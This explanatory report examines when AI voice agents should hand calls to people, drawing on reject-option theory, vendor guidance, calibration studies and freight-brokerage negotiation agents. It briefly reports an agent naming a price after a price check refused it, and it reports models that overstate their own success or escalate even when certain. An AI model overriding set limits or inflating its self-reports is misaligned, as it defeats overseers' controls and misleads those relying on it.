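The 80% is therefore the figure to doubt. It will be much lower when the mistake benefits the person who hears it, as "nineteen fifty" did. If a read-back caught no such mistakes, the handover threshold for a $300 error would drop back to about 2%. A read-back also cannot supply information the agent never asked for, such as the length of the trailer. It wouldn't catch the problem with the Saturday promise either, because the dispatcher would gladly confirm it. To check that promise, the agent needs the warehouse's opening hours, and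 a tool call to fetch them costs less than asking a question or involving an employee.

Sometimes the agent can avoid an error just by listening for longer. Latif and colleagues simulated speakers who corrected themselves, as the carrier in the freight experiment did. When the agent waited for the end of the utterance before taking a risky action, it acted on the abandoned words in 2.4% of cases instead of 38.6%, with an added delay of 0.44 seconds. They did not confirm this on recorded audio, and a real agent would still have to judge when the utterance had ended.

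### Classifiers that may decline to answer

The *H*/*W* rule is an application of Chow's reject rule, published in 1970 for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories and may decline to sort some of them. If an error costs 1 and declining costs *c*, the classifier should answer only when the probability that its best answer is correct exceeds 1 − *c*. In the Saturday example, *c* is 6/300. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of this research, adds that declining has to cost more than a correct answer, or the classifier should always decline, and less than an error, or the option is pointless.

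*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not require exact probabilities. If a classifier answers only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, it will answer whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. Similarly, the agent should hand over the call whether a risky promise has a 10% or a 30% chance of being wrong, so the broker needs a precise estimate only when the chance is near the threshold.

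Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every declined case, whoever takes it next. Research on learning to defer drops that assumption. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the system learns a classifier and a "rejector", which decides for each input whether the classifier or the human expert should answer. It learns this from samples of the expert's own decisions. A broker's rejector could learn that an employee is much better than the agent at judging whether a delivery is feasible, but no better at hearing digits over engine noise, so only doubts about feasibility should go to her. The difficulty is that the broker would need records of what its employees decided on calls like these, including calls that the agent would normally finish alone.

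Neither approach deals with timing, because the classifier decides only once, while the call continues and the next sentence may settle the doubt without involving a person. Shaikh models handing over as a choice that recurs at every step, where the possibility of learning more is a reason to wait even when handing over looks slightly better at that moment. For a negotiating agent, this reason holds only as long as the agent keeps talking without promising anything.

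### The triggers that companies use

Vendors' guides mostly list signs that should prompt an escalation, without calculating when one is worthwhile. *The human-in-the-loop (HITL) pattern for voice agents* (Hall, 2026), written for the software vendor LiveKit, lists six, including financial or legal risk, low confidence, a frustrated caller and a subject outside the agent's authority. Intercom's *Building an AI-Human Phone Support Workflow That Actually Works* lists five, including a request for a person and a failed attempt to solve the problem.

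The amount of money under discussion is a stand-in for *W*. Hall would let an agent handle a $50 billing question alone but involve a person in a $5,000 refund. This works when a mistake would cost about as much as the amount under discussion, which is roughly true of refunds but not of freight. The freight charge for the Dallas load is about $1,900. A price error on it cost $35, while a wrong temperature could ruin cargo worth many times the charge, even if nobody mentioned a dollar figure. A broker would do better to estimate in advance what an error in each field of the booking would cost.

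It also matters whether the company puts the limit in the language model's instructions or in ordinary code. In Hall's sample code, the rule that billing disputes over $500 go to a supervisor is in the instructions, so it holds only if the model calls the handover tool. Ordinary code might as well enforce the limit, since comparing a number with 500 takes no judgement.

For terms outside the agent's authority, *p* is practically 1, and the agent should hand over or refuse whenever *W* is larger than *H*. But the agent can fail to notice that it has reached such a term. In the freight experiment, GPT-Live named a price after the price check had refused it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for how agents and people should share work, has the agent declare that it is abstaining and give a category, such as insufficient evidence or an authority boundary. The category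 helps determine who should take over, since anyone can ask the dispatcher to repeat a number but only someone with the authority can approve $2,300.

Vendors differ on what should happen when a caller asks for a person. Intercom recommends an immediate transfer and describes sending such callers back to the AI as the most reliably negative pattern in these deployments. Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff* says the company's software also transfers immediately by default, but it shows developers how to withhold the transfer until the caller has given an email address or the agent has opened a case. This saves the employee some typing, but it makes help depend on a task the agent may be failing at. If the agent keeps mishearing the email address, for example, that may be why the caller wants a person.

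A dispatcher who asks for a person during a negotiation may simply expect someone easier to bargain with, so the request doesn't necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong. If employees can pay more than the agent can, carriers will soon learn to ask for a person. A broker that grants these requests should probably set the same maximum rate for employees and the agent.

Frustration is the weakest of these signs for the errors in the Dallas call. A dispatcher who has just heard a price $35 higher than she asked for sounds content, and she cannot be annoyed about a loading time she does not know is missing.

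### Can a model's confidence set the threshold?

A 2% threshold is useful only if the company can tell a call with a 1% risk from one with a 5% risk. The obvious source for an estimate of that risk is the software's own confidence, of which there are several kinds.

Speech recognition can attach a score to each word, but the score only measures whether the word was transcribed correctly. Latif and colleagues argue that an action is right only if the agent recovered the content correctly, the speaker was addressing the agent, and the speaker was entitled to ask. If each of these is 95% likely and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is only 86%. Even on a phone call with one dispatcher, she can turn to a colleague and say "sure" to him. In the freight experiment, the "Ok" that triggered a deal at 16,500 pesos was transcribed correctly, but the speaker was not accepting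 anything.

Latif and colleagues added a separate layer that decides whether a voice agent should act, wait, ask or stay silent. On recordings of people using voice assistants, it reduced the share of overheard side conversation that the agent acted on from 41% to 7–10%. But the agent served only 83–85% of valid requests, even assuming that its clarifying questions succeeded.

The language model can also estimate its own chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models do 100 programming tasks and then asked each to judge whether its finished work was correct. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks but put its chance of success at 77% on average. Asking halfway through did not fix the overconfidence. The GPT and Claude models usually became less confident as they worked, but their confidence fell about as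 much on tasks that later succeeded as on tasks that failed. Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates by up to 15 percentage points. For the GPT model, this only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction could have done that better.

Programming differs from phone negotiation, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found similar problems with short yes-or-no decisions about loans, hotel bookings, films and online comments. They tested eight models in 304 combinations of model and condition, and the model overestimated its accuracy in 66% of them. Averages can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

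They also told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and observed when each preferred to pass the decision to a person. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% to over 100%. A figure over 100% means that the model's fitted escalation rate stayed above half even when the prediction was certain to be correct. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold. A broker that moves its agent to a newer version of a model could therefore change how often the agent hands decisions to a person, even if its instructions stay the same.

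Telling a model the costs helps under some conditions. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as an escalation and gave it more room to reason, its share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 87%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly improved until it had both the costs and time to reason, which a phone agent lacks. After further training, the Qwen model did the calculation almost perfectly as long as it was told the accuracy. Without it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that, so only 48–68% of its decisions were right at the same cost ratio of four. A model can therefore learn the *H*/*W* rule, but someone still has to supply the accuracy, *p*.

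Small errors in *p* are expensive when the threshold is close to certainty. If the agent overestimates its accuracy by five percentage points, it will hand over only when the true risk of error is above 7%, instead of 2%. A promise with a 6% risk then costs the broker $18 on average, three times the price of a handover. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small model's confidence against the final outcome of its tasks and reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 points to under 12. That is a large improvement, though in simulated text environments, and even a 10-point gap would be too large to apply a 2% threshold reliably.

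An agent can also make errors at many points in a call. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that accurate confidence at each step does not give accurate confidence for the whole task. For example, if a booking has ten fields, each with a 2% risk of error, and the errors are independent, about 18% of bookings contain at least one. If the errors all occur together on the few calls with a bad connection, only 2% do. The confidence in each field could be equally accurate in both cases. Lin and colleagues also found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. They found that averaging over all stages hid overconfidence late in a task, which in a negotiation is when the agent agrees to the terms.

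Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested what agents do rather than what they estimate. They wrote 263 pairs of text-based tasks, in which one version was safe to carry out and the other contained a reason to stop, such as conflicting records. A pair counts only if the agent handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that guesses gets at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Some agents noticed the problem only after taking an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight before checking that a replacement existed. Models have improved since, but better general ability may not be enough, because Liu and colleagues found it largely unrelated to whether agents stop when they should.

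According to the survey on the reject option, Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are inexact estimates from data, and on this evidence an agent's own score is such an estimate. A company can count errors instead. If employees listen to *n* calls of one type and find no mistake in, say, the loading time, the company can be 95% sure that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, as long as future calls resemble the ones they heard. For a 2% threshold, 150 calls without an error are enough, but for the temperature they would need about 18,000. No broker is going to check that many, so the sensible policy is to have the agent read back every temperature, however confident it is, and also get the figure in writing.

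### Containment as a target

Many call centres judge an automated system by its containment, so every handover counts against it. If a company rewards each contained call with a bonus of *B*, a handover costs whoever tunes the agent *H* + *B*, and the threshold for handing over rises from *H*/*W* to (*H* + *B*)/*W*. A $6 bonus raises it from 2% to 4%. If the company measures only containment, *W* drops out of the calculation, and an agent that never hands over scores best.

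According to McKinsey's *When AI voice agents struggle*, when a company tracks the share of calls handled without an employee, or the cost per contact, the agent persists with calls it should transfer, and customers have to call again. McKinsey recommends measuring repeat calls, the total cost of solving a problem and satisfaction instead. It gives no data for the effect, but there is some from human call-centre workers.

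In 2018 a mid-sized US bank began deducting 20 points from an employee's score for each call she transferred. Calls started at 80 points and could earn up to 20 more for speed. According to ICMI's *Tackling Transferred Calls Through Your Agent Scorecard*, written by one of the researchers who studied the change, the median transfer rate for one type of request fell from 13.6% to 8.9% within six months. Rates had previously ranged from 4% to 37%, so some of the transfers that stopped were presumably unnecessary. But when Hathaway, Kagan and Dada tested such penalties in experiments for *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (2023), people transferred even less often than the money at stake justified.

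Software is not paid, so it will not overreact for the same reason, but the developers who write its instructions and choose which version to keep do respond to targets. Salesforce lists "reduced agent transfers" among the benefits of its more controlled handovers, without separating needless transfers from needed ones.

Vendors also disagree about what level of containment is normal. Intercom reports 20–40% for well-configured voice agents in 2025 and 2026. Hall describes escalations falling from 30% of calls in the first month to 5% in the sixth, which would be a containment of 95%, but cites no deployment. Both figures concern customer support, and both companies sell the software. On 1,000 calls a day at 12 minutes per handover, Hall's final figure would require 10 hours of employees' time a day, and Intercom's would require 120 to 160.

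A low escalation rate may mean that the agent is good or that it is reckless. A high rate is easier to interpret. The CHAP proposal suggests treating frequent abstentions as a sign of missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits, all of which the company can fix.

### When no person is free

The $6 figure for *H* assumes that an employee is always free to take the call. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one employee, random arrivals and randomly varying handling times, the average wait is the average handling time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the employee is busy. If calls average 12 minutes, a dispatcher waits an average of 12 minutes when the employee is busy half the time, and 48 minutes when the employee is busy 80% of the time. A dispatcher won't hold for 48 minutes and will give her truck to someone else.

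That loss belongs in *H*. If there is a 10% chance of losing the truck, and finding another costs $100, the handover costs $16 instead of $6, and the threshold for the Saturday promise rises from 2% to about 5%. If the agent can only promise or transfer, it should therefore take more risks whenever the office is busy, which is an uncomfortable rule because mistakes are then also less likely to be noticed. But the agent can also say it will call back, without making the promise.

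Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model when human employees should transfer a customer to an expert, and find that the best policy depends on how many customers are arriving and whether an expert is free. An employee with customers waiting has a reason to transfer early. A voice agent can take practically any number of calls at once, so for the agent only the expert's availability matters. In their numerical examples, adding a chatbot did not necessarily reduce the number of employees a company should have. Sometimes it was better to keep them and let them spend more time on each customer.

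The calls left for people are also harder. Intercom warns that employees notice their easy calls disappearing, and that a company needs fewer but more skilled people. A broker that cuts staff in proportion to the share of calls the AI handles alone will have the wrong number of people, and over time they will have less practice in ordinary negotiation.

*Learning When to Automate* (2026), a mathematical study of chatbots with human backup, considers a company that does not know in advance how often its chatbot will succeed at each type of task. The company learns this only from the tasks it lets the chatbot attempt, and every failed attempt adds to the employees' queue. A broker that sends every refrigerated load to an employee will not learn how well the agent handles them unless it tests the agent on recordings.

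The drawbacks of a transfer also depend on how it is done. In a survey by Dada and colleagues, customers preferred a "warm" transfer, in which the first agent explains the matter to the next, over a "cold" one without context, even if the warm transfer took longer. Hall claims that a reviewer with the full file decides in 10 to 30 seconds instead of minutes. For a negotiation, the file should include the audio of the disputed sentence, for the same reason that the employee's second opinion was worthless in the Dallas call. In some fields, even a smooth transfer may come too late. In debt collection, the effects of a first call by AI can persist after a person takes over.

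A company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Hall recommends that requests involving a customer go to a backup approver after 5 minutes, and warns that queues no one monitors fail without anyone noticing. He would rather have no approval step than one in which people approve without reading. In the CHAP proposal, the agent can ask an employee a multiple-choice question during the task, with a default answer that applies if she does not reply in time. The right default depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the agent is unsure about the loading time, it can carry on, mark the field as doubtful and let someone phone the dispatcher in the afternoon. If it is unsure whether it may promise Saturday unloading, the default should be to promise nothing.

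## Freight brokerage: who may agree the price

A freight broker earns the difference between what its customer pays to move a load and what the carrier charges. If the customer pays $2,200 for the Dallas load and the carrier gets $1,915, the broker keeps $285, from which it pays its staff. Automating the calls would save staff time, but every dollar added to the carrier's rate comes out of the $285, so the broker has reason to be careful about who agrees the rate. Vendors of voice agents have drawn opposite conclusions from this.

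### How a truckload is sold by phone

The broker posts the load's route, pickup date and trailer type on a load board, an online marketplace such as DAT or Truckstop. A carrier with a truck nearby phones in, or the broker phones carriers it has used before. According to *Freight Broker AI*, an article by CallSphere, which sells voice agents, many owners of small trucking firms are driving when a load appears, so a phone call reaches them better than an app does.

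The broker asks for the carrier's MC number, a federal registration number, and checks that the carrier has active operating authority and insurance. Then the two sides negotiate. Once they agree, the broker sends the carrier a rate confirmation to sign, which lists the load, the times and the price.

A price means little without the details of the load. CallSphere notes that a carrier offered "Chicago to Dallas, $2,800" still has to ask what the freight is, when it can load, what the receiver requires and who pays the lumper fee, a charge for unloading the truck. An error in any of these details can go unnoticed for an hour or for weeks.

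| Detail | Example of an error | When it usually comes to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate | $1,950 instead of $1,915 | When someone reads the rate confirmation closely, otherwise at the invoice |
| Pickup window | 8 a.m. instead of 10 | When the truck misses its slot |
| Equipment | A trailer that is too short | When the truck reaches the dock |
| Commodity and weight | Freight that is heavier than described or needs tarps | During loading |
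| Extra charges | A lumper fee that only one side thinks it agreed | At the invoice |

The wrong trailer is expensive because the broker must find another truck the same morning, but nobody disputes what happened. Disputes over extra charges come up long after the freight has arrived, when each side remembers the call differently. Cross and Kowalski, in *Is AI In Your TMS Helping Or Risking Everything*, an episode of their podcast for freight brokers, describe customers who pay less than the invoice and deny having agreed to the rest. They advise brokers to email the load details and the rate right after any phone agreement and to ask only for a "yes" in reply, since the customer has no reason to write up the agreement.

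The confirmation can also be wrong. Numeo's *The Carrier's Guide to AI Agents in Freight*, from a company that sells dispatch software to carriers, gives the example of a confirmation that lists $2.25 a mile when the agreed rate was $2.30. Over the roughly 780 miles from Dallas to Atlanta, the carrier would lose $39. Software that compares the confirmation with the agreed terms can catch this before the truck leaves, if its record of those terms is correct.

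### Agents that negotiate and book

HappyRobot's agents for brokers handle the whole call, from presenting the load and checking the carrier to negotiating and confirming the booking. In its case study of Circle Logistics, HappyRobot reports that the broker books 18% of its freight without human involvement, answers every call at any hour and has 10% higher margins. None of these vendor figures covers bookings with a wrong time or promises the broker had to take back. If "10% higher" means a tenth more profit, the Dallas broker would gain about $28 per load, and one missed pickup at $150 would cancel the gain from five loads.

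MODE Global (2026), a large broker that began with the same kind of incoming call, also reports that its agents answer every call immediately. Its only claim about price is "foundations for improved margins". It plans to give the agents more autonomy based on trust gained during testing, but it gives no error rate to justify that trust.

Much of the benefit of an AI phone agent comes from answering calls, which is a separate job from agreeing the price. According to HappyRobot, a meaningful share of MODE's callers could not haul the load they were calling about because they had the wrong trailer, no operating authority or incomplete paperwork. An agent can turn those callers away without any power over the rate.

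The better argument for letting the agent settle the rate is that deals left unfinished tend to fall through. *AI Freight Bot Debate* (Pulley, 2024) cites HappyRobot data showing that carriers who say "Let me check with the driver" call back only 13% of the time. Some of those carriers were probably declining politely, but a broker that says "let me check with my manager" on every call can expect to lose some trucks in the same way.

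Software can also bargain with many carriers at once. Calling 30 carriers for four minutes each would take one person two hours, but software making ten calls at a time would take 12 minutes. CallSphere's broker agent works this way, and *Hwy Haul Launches 'Miles', An Agentic AI Freight Platform* (2026), a company announcement, claims 20 to 30 or more simultaneous calls.

CallSphere says its agent handles 85–90% of standard negotiations and gets rates within 2.8% of those that experienced brokers negotiate, but it does not say whether those rates are higher or lower. If the agent pays 2.8% more on a $1,915 load, the extra $54 is almost a fifth of the broker's $285.

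Hey Bubba negotiates with freight brokers on behalf of truckers. The trucker chooses a route and a minimum price, and the agent phones five, ten or more brokers at once and books a load. Overdrive's *Hey Bubba, why hasn't AI taken over trucking?* (2026) reports that truckers have been slow to adopt it, even though it has been free so far. The version launched in 2025 could pursue only one load at a time. Its founder, Tapan Chaudhari, admitted that this was "just one call you could have made yourself".

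Chaudhari also limits who can use the version that makes parallel calls. He turned down a carrier that wanted to book 200 loads a week and pass them to other carriers, when its federal profile listed 20 trucks. This looked like double brokering, in which a carrier resells a load to a company that the broker has never checked. A minimum price would not have prevented this, because the risk came from who was booking the loads.

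### Agents that leave the price to a person

Numeo's *AI Phone Agents for Freight* says an agent "should never agree to a number on a call", because a rate is awkward and expensive to withdraw once a person believes there is a deal. A carrier that turned down other work because of a spoken rate will be angry if the company withdraws it, whether or not the rate is legally binding. Numeo adds that a good negotiator knows things the agent does not, such as how badly the company needs this route this week or how the other side behaved last month.

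Numeo recommends negotiating by email instead, so that a dispatcher can edit a message before it commits a truck. Its voice agents can still ask whether a load is available and take down an offer. The company sells software for negotiating by email, so the advice suits its product, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that. Email also avoids the risk of mishearing "1915" as "1950" on a bad phone line.

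Others in the industry have also stopped short of letting AI negotiate. Ulugbek Ergashev, co-founder of the trucking software company Datatruck, told FreightWaves that AI was not yet ready to talk to brokers and negotiate loads (*AI moving from back office to driver’s seat in trucking operations*). Truckstop's voice assistant for drivers, AVA, finds loads and says whether a rate is good, then connects the driver to the broker so the driver can make the deal. FreightWaves' *Truckstop.com launches industry’s first voice-native carrier assistant* reports that nothing is booked until the driver gives the command.

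Gathering facts is also a large job in itself. Johnson (2025) reports that one agent at C.H. Robinson, the largest US freight broker, collected 318,000 tracking updates from a single type of phone call in September 2025, by the company's own count. FreightWaves' *Inside Hirschbach's push into AI driver communication* describes an agent that automates more than 300 check-ins a week at the trucking company Hirschbach, asking drivers for their details and checking whether they have arrived for pickup or delivery. If the agent records an arrival wrongly, someone can usually correct it by calling again or checking the truck's GPS position.

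Some software negotiates mainly in writing rather than by phone. Chain's booking agent works mainly by email and text, stays within price limits that the broker sets and passes anything outside them to an employee. Its customers generally have people handle hazardous, specialised or valuable loads. In FreightWaves' *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'*, Chain's chief revenue officer, Kevin Coomes, said the company avoids relying on voice because many drivers prefer to talk to people. Amazon's freight service, Relay, has a text assistant that negotiates rates and pickup times, but only with carriers that have strong performance scores.

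Coomes also said that carriers generally think they are dealing with the broker they have always dealt with. That may help Chain's customers book trucks, but a carrier who believes he is writing to the employee who approved his waiting time last month may reasonably assume that this month's "no problem" carries the same authority.

The evidence on how carriers feel about voice agents is mostly anecdotal. Pulley quotes Matt Silver, one of two brothers in freight who disagree about the technology, complaining of drivers who yell "Agent! Agent!" at bots. Pulley then asks whether a bot that misunderstands is worse than a person who never picks up. CallSphere claims that after a 60-day adjustment period, carriers book with its agents almost as often as with human brokers, but offers no independent check.

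### Agents that only sort the calls

CallSphere sells trucking companies the opposite design. When a broker phones with an offer, the agent in CallSphere's *Logistics Dispatch Voice Agent 2026* "does not negotiate". It takes down the route, trailer type, target rate and pickup window, then passes the call to the right dispatcher with a summary within 90 seconds.

CallSphere doesn't explain why one customer's agent may agree a price and the other's may not, but the two businesses differ. A broker may have to call dozens of carriers for one load, and most of the calls are unsuccessful. A company with 30 trucks has one or two dispatchers per shift, and each load they accept occupies a truck for days and determines where it will next be empty. The dispatcher therefore makes fewer decisions but has to consider more than the rate.

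An agent that only sorts calls avoids most wrong commitments because it promises nothing except a transfer. It can still get details wrong, and if its summary gives the wrong pickup window, the dispatcher may negotiate from it without checking. Sorting also helps little when nobody is available to take the transfer, so at 2 a.m. a small carrier may have to choose between letting the agent book the load and going without the booking.

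### A ceiling that rises each round

If a broker lets an agent negotiate, the broker can enforce a maximum price in ordinary code. *Conversational AI for Freight Sales Intelligence*, a project built on HappyRobot's platform, shows how such a limit can work. The project is a demonstration and not a deployed system. Leiñena's *HappyRobot Carrier Engagement API* describes a similar project as the take-home assignment for a job interview at HappyRobot.

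The demonstration allows up to three rounds of haggling. Its "load-board rate" is the most the broker will pay, and the other figures are percentages below it. For a $3,000 load, rounded to the nearest $50, they are:

| Stage | Calculation | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening offer | $3,000 × (1 − 0.15) | $2,550 |
| Ceiling in round 1 | $3,000 × (1 − 0.08) | $2,750 |
| Ceiling in round 2 | $3,000 × (1 − 0.05) | $2,850 |
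| Ceiling in round 3 | $3,000 × (1 − 0) | $3,000 |

Suppose the carrier asks for $2,900. The agent submits the figure to the program, which rejects it because it is above $2,750. If the carrier comes down to $2,825 in the second round, the program approves it. In the third round, the program would approve anything up to $3,000 but never more, whatever the carrier argues.

The rising ceiling lets the agent save money when carriers settle early and still cover the load when they don't. But carriers can easily learn the pattern. One that calls the same broker every week may notice that refusing twice can earn it up to $250 more, and will then do so.

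A limit in code also fails if the code is wrong. The project's pricing formula sets a ceiling, but according to its feature list, the agent starts high and negotiates down, never going below the load-board rate. In the sample call, the agent quotes $2,875 and the carrier offers to do the job for $2,500. The program rejects the offer and suggests $2,706, which the carrier accepts. A broker buying transport would pay $206 more than the carrier asked. Code enforces a floor as reliably as a ceiling, so the broker should test whether the program accepts an obviously good offer.

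CallSphere's sample code for brokers contains two conflicting price limits. The instructions to the language model set a maximum of 105% of the market rate, while the pricing code sets it at 120%. At a market rate of $1,900, the limits are $1,995 and $2,280.

The code also has a gap between the limits. When a carrier's price is under the ceiling but leaves the broker a margin below 8%, the program splits the difference between the two sides' figures without checking the result. If the customer pays $1,950, the agent has offered $1,748 and the carrier wants $2,200, the program has the agent offer $1,974, which is below both maximums but would lose the broker $24.

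### What a price limit cannot catch

Numeo warns that voice agents sometimes mishear load numbers and cities, so the agent may price the wrong load. If the dispatcher asks about load 4415 and the agent hears 4450, the program will fetch the ceiling for load 4450. If that ceiling is $3,000, the program will approve $2,700 for a trip that should cost $1,900. The agent can guard against this by reading back the route and pickup date, which the dispatcher is more likely to check than a four-digit number.

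Extra charges can also take the total above the broker's maximum without being caught. If the dispatcher says "nineteen fifteen plus the lumper", the agent may submit $1,915, get approval and accept, even though a $150 lumper fee brings the total to $2,065 and the broker's maximum is $2,000. The program should require the total, with each charge in its own field, and refuse to approve a price while any field is empty. Hey Bubba's agent asks brokers about tarps, chains and ramps during the negotiation, when the trucker can still charge for the extra work. The calls are also recorded, so the trucker has evidence if the broker described the freight wrongly.

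An agent may not be able to decide whether to accept some charges. For example, a carrier may want payment for deadhead, the empty miles it drives to reach the pickup. Cross and Kowalski say there is no standard rule. A driver near Dallas who asks for deadhead pay is easy to replace, but in the Nevada desert there may be no other truck within 150 miles. If every carrier asks for it, the broker's maximum is probably too low, and an agent that can only reject prices above the maximum will make 30 calls without booking a truck.

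Promises about timing contain no price, so the program counts "They'll have you unloaded by noon" as costing nothing, but the carrier may have booked the truck's next load for two o'clock. As with the promise of Saturday unloading, the agent should look up the facts before making the promise.

Parallel calls add the risk of promising the same load or truck twice. While an agent negotiates with ten carriers over one load, two dispatchers can accept within seconds of each other, each at an acceptable price. Hey Bubba's agent has the same problem when it negotiates with several brokers for one truck. CallSphere's sample code stops the calls once a carrier books, but by then the agent may already have told a second carrier that it has the load. The booking system should reserve the load for one carrier before the agent accepts, and the agent should tell the other carriers that the load may be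 gone.

Code can restrict price better than any other term. With a maximum of $2,000, the Dallas broker can overpay a carrier who wanted $1,915 by at most $85, as long as the program has the right load and all the charges. Numeo would keep the agent from deciding the price but let it confirm appointments, where a mistake can cost $150. That approach has some merit, because neither side gains from a wrong appointment, so a read-back will catch that mistake more often than it will catch a price that is too high. But a broker whose staff check every rate while the agent makes unrestricted promises about unloading is using its staff to check the wrong term.

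### How well language models bargain

A limit keeps an agent from agreeing to the worst prices, but the agent may still get a poor one. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in 1,800 simulated text negotiations each. The model was the buyer or the seller and haggled over a single price with a program whose hidden limit, urgency and bargaining style the researchers had set. Because the researchers knew the program's limit, they could measure how much of the available gain each model won.

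If a broker will pay at most $2,000 and the carrier will accept at least $1,700, there is $300 to divide. Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of the possible deals. In the deals they closed, Claude Opus 4.6 won 70% of the available gain on average and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro won 52%, although Doubao closed the most deals. On the $300 range, Claude would pay about $1,790 and Doubao about $1,843. A broker that compared models only by the number of deals closed would choose Doubao and pay about $53 more per load.

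A simple program that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer also closed a deal in 99.9% of the cases where one was possible, but it won only 39% of the gain. Twelve of the 13 models clearly did better than this program, while the older GPT-4o-mini did worse.

All 13 models won less when the other side's language gave honest hints about its bargaining style, even though the hints should have helped them. Friendly wording led models to concede too much, and pressure made their bargaining erratic, although the wording never changed the price that the program had already chosen. The loss ranged from about 1 to 6 percentage points of the available gain, or $3 to $19 on the $300 range. It shrank for all 11 models retested with real products and their price histories. Freight has market rates that an agent can look up, so giving it those rates may make friendly wording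 less likely to sway it.

If the agent lacks context, as Numeo argues, one remedy is to supply it. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 accurate probabilities about the other side's limit, urgency and style, but this closed only 1% of the gap between the model and the best strategy they could calculate. Giving it the actual values closed the whole gap. A broker rarely knows a carrier's actual minimum. Its experienced staff have knowledge closer to the probabilities, which helped the model very little.

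The models mostly stayed within their limits. Seven of them never made an invalid move or an offer outside the permitted range, and the worst, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in about 2% of conversations. A check in code is worth having even for the best models, because a model with no violations in 1,800 conversations could still have a true violation rate of about one in 600.

Real calls would be harder. The models bargained in writing, over one number, and those that could reason before answering did so at the highest setting, which would take too long on a phone call. The test also separated the message in each turn from the decision to offer, accept or reject. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) likewise built a bargaining test in which only tool calls make binding offers. In such tests, a model can write "nineteen fifty sounds fair" without offering that price, but a dispatcher who hears it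 on the phone will take it as the offer.

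## A test of how accurately voice agents record details

The models that Zhang and colleagues tested received every number in writing. A phone agent has to hear the number first, and the Dallas agent went wrong at that step, before it started bargaining. *Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) measured how often voice agents store a spoken detail correctly. A text-based agent completed all 200 tasks. The voice agents did much worse, even though the simulated caller was fully cooperative.

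Soham Ray works for Sierra, which builds and sells AI agents for customer service, and Victor Barres works for Mercor, which supplies experts and data for training AI. Both companies supported the study. Sierra's business gives it some interest in the finding that an agent's instructions matter a great deal. But Ray and Barres have published their code and materials, so other researchers can repeat the test.

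### How the test works

Each task is a short call about a record with one missing field. The agent sees the field's name, asks the caller for the value and submits it once. The caller is a language model with a synthetic voice. It gives the value only when asked, spells it accurately on request and corrects any wrong read-back.

The test has 20 tasks for each of ten kinds of value, from dates to names of medicines. Half of the values are easy and half are hard. Hard names are rare, for instance, and hard codes are longer or contain characters that sound alike. The agent succeeds only if the stored value matches the correct one exactly, so an address with one wrong letter counts as a failure. A call that runs past four minutes also fails.

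Every task takes place under three sound conditions. The regular call has no added difficulties of this kind. The noisy one has background noise, muffled speech and short gaps in the audio. In the third, the caller interrupts, restarts sentences and says things like "mm-hmm" while the agent is talking. Ray and Barres report two measures of success:

- **Pass@1** is the share of tasks that the agent gets right in the regular call.
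- **Pass³** is the share that it gets right in all three calls. An agent that stores a date correctly twice and wrongly once gets no credit for that task.

The test covered Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, which ran with both minimal and very high reasoning effort. Each of these four configurations worked under two sets of instructions. One told the agent that the record had to be exactly right and suggested checking letter by letter when unsure, but left the decision to the agent. The other required the agent to ask for the value, have it spelled or read it back, correct any mistake and get a confirmation before submitting. Running 200 tasks under three conditions, with every configuration and both sets of instructions, took 4,800 calls.

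All four configurations use models that take in and produce audio directly, so the results may not hold for a cascade like the Dallas agent. GPT-Live, which misheard fewer amounts than the cascades in the freight experiment, was not in the test either. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced GPT-Live's release to developers on 10 September.

### How often the agents were right

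When the agents chose how to verify, they got 14–41% of the tasks right in all three conditions. Under the prescribed routine they got 37–54% right, and the calls took 21–28 seconds longer. Grok did best when the agents chose for themselves. The routine narrowed the gap between the companies, so the instructions a broker writes may matter about as much as the model it picks.

Pass³ is a demanding measure, and the agents scored higher on regular calls alone. Averaged over easy and hard values, they were right in about 54% of those calls when they used their own methods and in about 79% when they followed the fixed routine. Even with that routine, a quiet line and a patient caller, they got about a fifth of the values wrong.

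More reasoning did not reliably help. Raising GPT-Realtime-2's reasoning effort from minimal to very high increased its Pass³ from 15% to 20% when it chose its own checks, but lowered it from 45.5% to 38.5% under the routine.

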